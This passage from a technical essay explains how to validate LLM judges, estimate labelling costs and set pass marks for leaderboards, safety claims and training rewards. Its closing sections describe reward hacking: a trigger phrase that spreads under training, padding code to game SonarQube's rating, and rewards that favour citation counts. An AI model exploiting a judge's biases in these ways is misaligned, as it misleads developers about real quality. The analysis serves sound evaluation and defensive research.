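Human panels can also be unreliable. Raters anchor on numbers they have seen, and programmers sometimes say they have understood code when they haven't. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), an LLM judge compared ten pairs of AI-written research reports, and five experts compared each pair. The judge matched an individual expert's choice 68% of the time, more often than two experts matched each other. With only ten pairs, the interval is wide (54% to 80%), but the result shows that a single expert's opinion may be a poor reference. Someone who distrusts panels would rather measure outcomes, such as how long maintenance takes or whether a chatbot's advice worked.

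Outcomes are closer to what people care about, so they should take priority where an experiment can produce them at reasonable cost. But the available records are often poor labels too, as with the misfiled bug reports. Outcomes also arrive late, and in safety work the outcome may be the harm the evaluation is meant to prevent.

*Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of research on how websites get into AI-written answers, suggests the practical compromise of accepting a judge "as a measured instrument, not as an unexamined source of truth". It recommends that researchers validate their judge on human labels and also keep one observable measure that needs no judge, such as whether users click a link.

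### A validation procedure

Most of what software engineers learned about testing metrics applies to LLM judges, with some changes.

1. **State the attribute and the decision.** Write down what deserves a flag and what will depend on the label before choosing a tool. The International Network warns that automation can draw evaluators towards whatever a machine can score easily. With an LLM judge, the definition is in the prompt, so the human raters need the same definition. Researchers should also validate the label that enters the result, as *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) does, because a final label may combine several decisions. If it depends on five independent decisions that are each right 95% of the time, all five will be right only 77% of the time.

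2. **Collect blind labels from several people.** At least three people should rate each item without seeing the judge's verdict or knowing which system produced the item. The review of healthcare studies ranks a reference that experts create independently above an expert review of the judge's finished verdicts. Other language models cannot replace the people.

3. **Measure how much the people disagree.** If experts have a kappa of 0.5 with each other, a judge can hardly be expected to reach 0.8 with each of them. Disagreement may also come from an unclear definition. In *Tiny Moves*, the experts and the judge turned out to have different rules for when naming one member of a protein family was specific enough. Once researchers settle such a rule, they need new items to test the judge, because they wrote the rule with the old ones in view.

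4. **Report precision, recall and the false-positive rate at the cut-off in use.** AUC and kappa can accompany these figures but not replace them. Researchers should report items on which an LLM judge gave no usable verdict separately, and have people label them.

5. **Beat a trivial baseline.** For code, the baseline is the number of lines. For an LLM judge it could be the length of the answer, the most common label or a search for phrases such as "I can't help". Both should label the same items. If the judge and the baseline differ in correctness on fewer than six items, even a perfect score on those items is not significant at the 5% level.

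6. **Test each subgroup and each system.** This matters more for LLM judges, because they may favour related models and their skill varies with language. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) examined 33 papers and found widespread reliance on a single judge and a tendency to trust its verdicts too much. A check in English says little about a judge's accuracy in Yoruba. The survey of website research recommends a judge from a different model family than the system under test.

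7. **Hold out fresh data.** A static analyser usually has default settings, but people can rewrite an LLM judge's prompt dozens of times until it fits the labels. The International Network suggests, as a starting point, using 70% to 80% of an evaluation's items for such adjustments and keeping 20% to 30% for the final result. With 300 labelled items, 20% of them positive, a quarter held out would contain only 15 positives. A recall of 0.8 would then have a margin of about 20 points, so the number of positives in the held-out set matters more than the percentage.

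8. **Repeat after any change of model, prompt or task.** An LLM judge can change even when its user changes nothing. The judge in the fake-citations study searched the web. After it had checked 16,500 citations, the share it labelled fabricated rose from 37% to 49%, although the mix of citations had hardly changed. When the researcher had it judge 500 earlier citations again with identical prompts, about one verdict in six was different. Mixing a fixed set of already labelled items into a long run would reveal such a shift early.

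### What the labels cost

The number of labels needed to estimate a proportion *p* to within a margin *d*, with 95% confidence, is about

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

If precision is near 0.8 and the margin of error is five points, *n* is 246. The judge has already flagged the items, so raters only need to label a random 246 of them. At two minutes per item, the pace of the warning inspections by Lenarduzzi and colleagues, three raters who each label all 246 would need about 25 hours in total.

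Estimating recall also requires 246 items, but they must all be true cases, and nobody knows in advance which items those are. If 2% of items are true cases, a random sample needs about 12,300 items to include 246 of them. Rating that sample would take the same three raters 1,230 hours, and few projects have that much rater time.

The solution is to sample some groups of items more heavily than others, but the choice of groups matters. Suppose a chatbot has given 100,000 answers, of which 2,000 are unsafe. The judge flags 1,600 of the unsafe answers and 980 safe ones. The other 400 unsafe answers are among the 97,420 it did not flag.

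Sampling the flagged and unflagged answers separately helps little. The uncertainty in recall comes mostly from the missed cases, which make up only one in 244 unflagged answers. The best split is about 500 flagged answers and 10,000 unflagged ones.

Suppose a second, more sensitive judge marks 5,000 of the unflagged answers as suspicious, including 360 of the 400 missed cases. Raters can then concentrate on those 5,000 answers.

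| Sampling method | Answers to label | Hours for three raters |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 12,300 | 1,230 |
| Flagged and unflagged answers separately | 10,500 | 1,050 |
| Flagged, suspicious and other answers separately | 3,100 | 310 |

The last row covers about 270 flagged answers, 1,120 suspicious ones and 1,670 others. Researchers have to weight the results by the size of each group, because each sampled suspicious answer represents four or five answers and each sampled answer from the others represents 55.

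The large weights make the estimate fragile. The raters would expect to find fewer than one unsafe answer among the 1,670. If they found none, there could still be about 166 unsafe answers in the group they came from, which would put recall at 75% instead of 80%. Finding one would add 55 missed cases to the estimate. A second judge that misses the same cases as the first would save much less labour, because most of the missed cases would remain in the largest group.

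Planting known cases takes less work than collecting natural ones. A researcher can write 246 unsafe answers, or insert 246 faults into good code, and count how many the judge catches. This measures recall on the planted cases, which may be easier to spot than natural ones. Low recall is a good reason to reject a judge, since one that misses obvious planted faults is unlikely to find subtle natural ones, but high recall is a weaker reason to accept one.

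The margin of error a project can accept depends on how it will use the labels, and not every project needs one as small as five points. With 62 true cases the margin is ten points, which is enough to tell a recall of 0.8 from one of 0.5.

### Pass marks for a leaderboard

A leaderboard needs a judge with similar error rates on every system, even if those rates are fairly high.

Suppose 30% of the answers from each of two systems are faulty. If the judge's recall is ten points higher on one system than on the other, the fault rates it reports will differ by three points even though the systems are equally good. To estimate the difference in recall to within ten points, when recall is about 0.8, people would have to find 123 faulty answers from each system, which means labelling about 410 answers per system. Even if they find no difference in recall, gaps of less than three points should still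 be treated as ties on a leaderboard. Halving this three-point threshold would take four times as many labels.

To pass here, a judge's error rates on different systems must differ by no more than a set limit, which cannot be checked from its overall agreement rate alone. Leaderboard operators who cannot afford labels for every system could still publish broad tiers.

### Pass marks for a safety claim

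A claim that a model rarely gives unsafe answers depends mainly on the judge's recall. False alarms matter less, because people can read all the flagged answers if there are few.

Suppose a developer wants to claim that fewer than 1% of a model's answers are unsafe. The judge flags 50 of 10,000 answers, and people confirm that all 50 are unsafe. Since 1% of 10,000 is 100, the judge has to catch at least half of the unsafe answers for the claim to hold. But the count of 50 is subject to chance, and the long-run average could be as high as 66 flagged answers per 10,000. The judge's recall therefore has to be at least 66%, and the lower end of its interval should be above 66%. A judge that caught 40 of 50 known unsafe answers would just pass, with an interval from about 69% to 91%.

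To support a stronger claim, such as a limit of 0.7% with the same 50 flags, the judge would need a recall of at least 94%. The developer should set the pass mark from the claim before looking at the judge's results, or they will be tempted to choose a claim that the judge happens to support.

The known unsafe answers also have to resemble the ones the model would give. If they are all blunt replies to blunt requests, they don't support a claim about covert requests, on which both judges and people tend to do worse. The claim should cover only the kinds of requests and the languages on which the judge has passed.

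### Pass marks for a training reward

Developers also use judges and test suites to train models. In one common method, reinforcement learning with group comparisons, a model writes several answers to each question, and training makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. A good answer's average advantage over a bad one is the rate at which the judge passes good answers minus the rate at which it passes bad ones, a difference known as Youden's J. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in such rewards, explains that J scales the training signal. It also observes that developers often treat the reward as exact.

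*Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives that, over a long training run, wrong answers should die out if J is above zero and take over if it is below zero. SonarQube's rating had a J of −0.14 on the expert panel's files, so in this simple model a system trained on it would learn to write code that experts find hard to maintain.

By this result, any judge with a J above zero would pass. That threshold is too low, because J is an average over the answers the model gave at the time of measurement, and training changes those answers.

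Suppose a judge passes 90% of good answers and 3% of ordinary bad ones. One bad answer in 500 contains a phrase that makes the judge pass it every time. The overall false-positive rate is 3.2%, so J is 0.87. A sample of 246 bad answers would probably include none with the phrase. But answers with the phrase pass more often than good answers, so training can make the phrase more common. If it spreads to 60% of bad answers, the false-positive rate rises to 61% and J falls to 0.29.

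*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same problem by splitting a judge's score into true quality, bias and random noise. Reward hacking occurs when training raises the average bias. Noise is less dangerous because it favours no particular kind of answer and tends to average out.

SonarQube's formula is easy to exploit. The five-line class that got a D had 35 minutes of estimated repairs. Adding 19 lines of pointless code that breaks no rules would bring its debt ratio below 5% and earn it an A. A person has little reason to do this, but a model trained on the rating could find the exploit by trial and error. This makes the non-exploitability criterion from software metrics much harder to meet.

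Rewarding answers for their citations is similarly tempting. The fake-citations study trained a simple model to compare answers using only surface features, such as the number of citations, without checking whether the sources existed. The model rated answers from post-trained models (language models that had been further trained to act as assistants) higher in 86% of comparisons, but in only 52% when both answers had the same number of citations. A reward like this would mostly favor answers with more citations, and the post-trained models fabricated far more citations when asked for sources. The study did not use the reward to train any language model, so it doesn't show that such rewards caused the fabrication.

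Leaky rewards do not always do visible damage. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment with test suites that accepted some wrong programs. The leak inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points, and stricter tests removed the inflation, but the study found no effect on its other measures. This fits the prediction for a J above zero. However, the leaks were concentrated in particular tasks, which tended to be the same across model families. The study concludes that averages are the wrong level for checking a reward.

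A judge should therefore meet a stricter standard, under which it passes no identifiable kind of bad answer more often than it passes good answers. People can look for such bad answers by trying to fool the judge before training starts, as FrontierCode's task writers do with its grader. They will not find everything, so the check has to continue during training, with new human labels on the model's latest answers.

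A judge also has to distinguish between the answers it compares. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) therefore measures how often a judge gives every answer in a group the same reward, since such a group provides no training signal even if all the verdicts are correct. A lenient judge may do well on a mixed validation set and still be a poor reward for a strong model, because it passes nearly everything the model writes.

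Developers should also keep at least one measure out of training, such as ratings from people or a judge of a different kind. If the reward keeps rising while that measure stays flat or falls, the model may have found a way to exploit the judge, and the judge's error rates from before training are no longer a reliable estimate of how often its labels are wrong.
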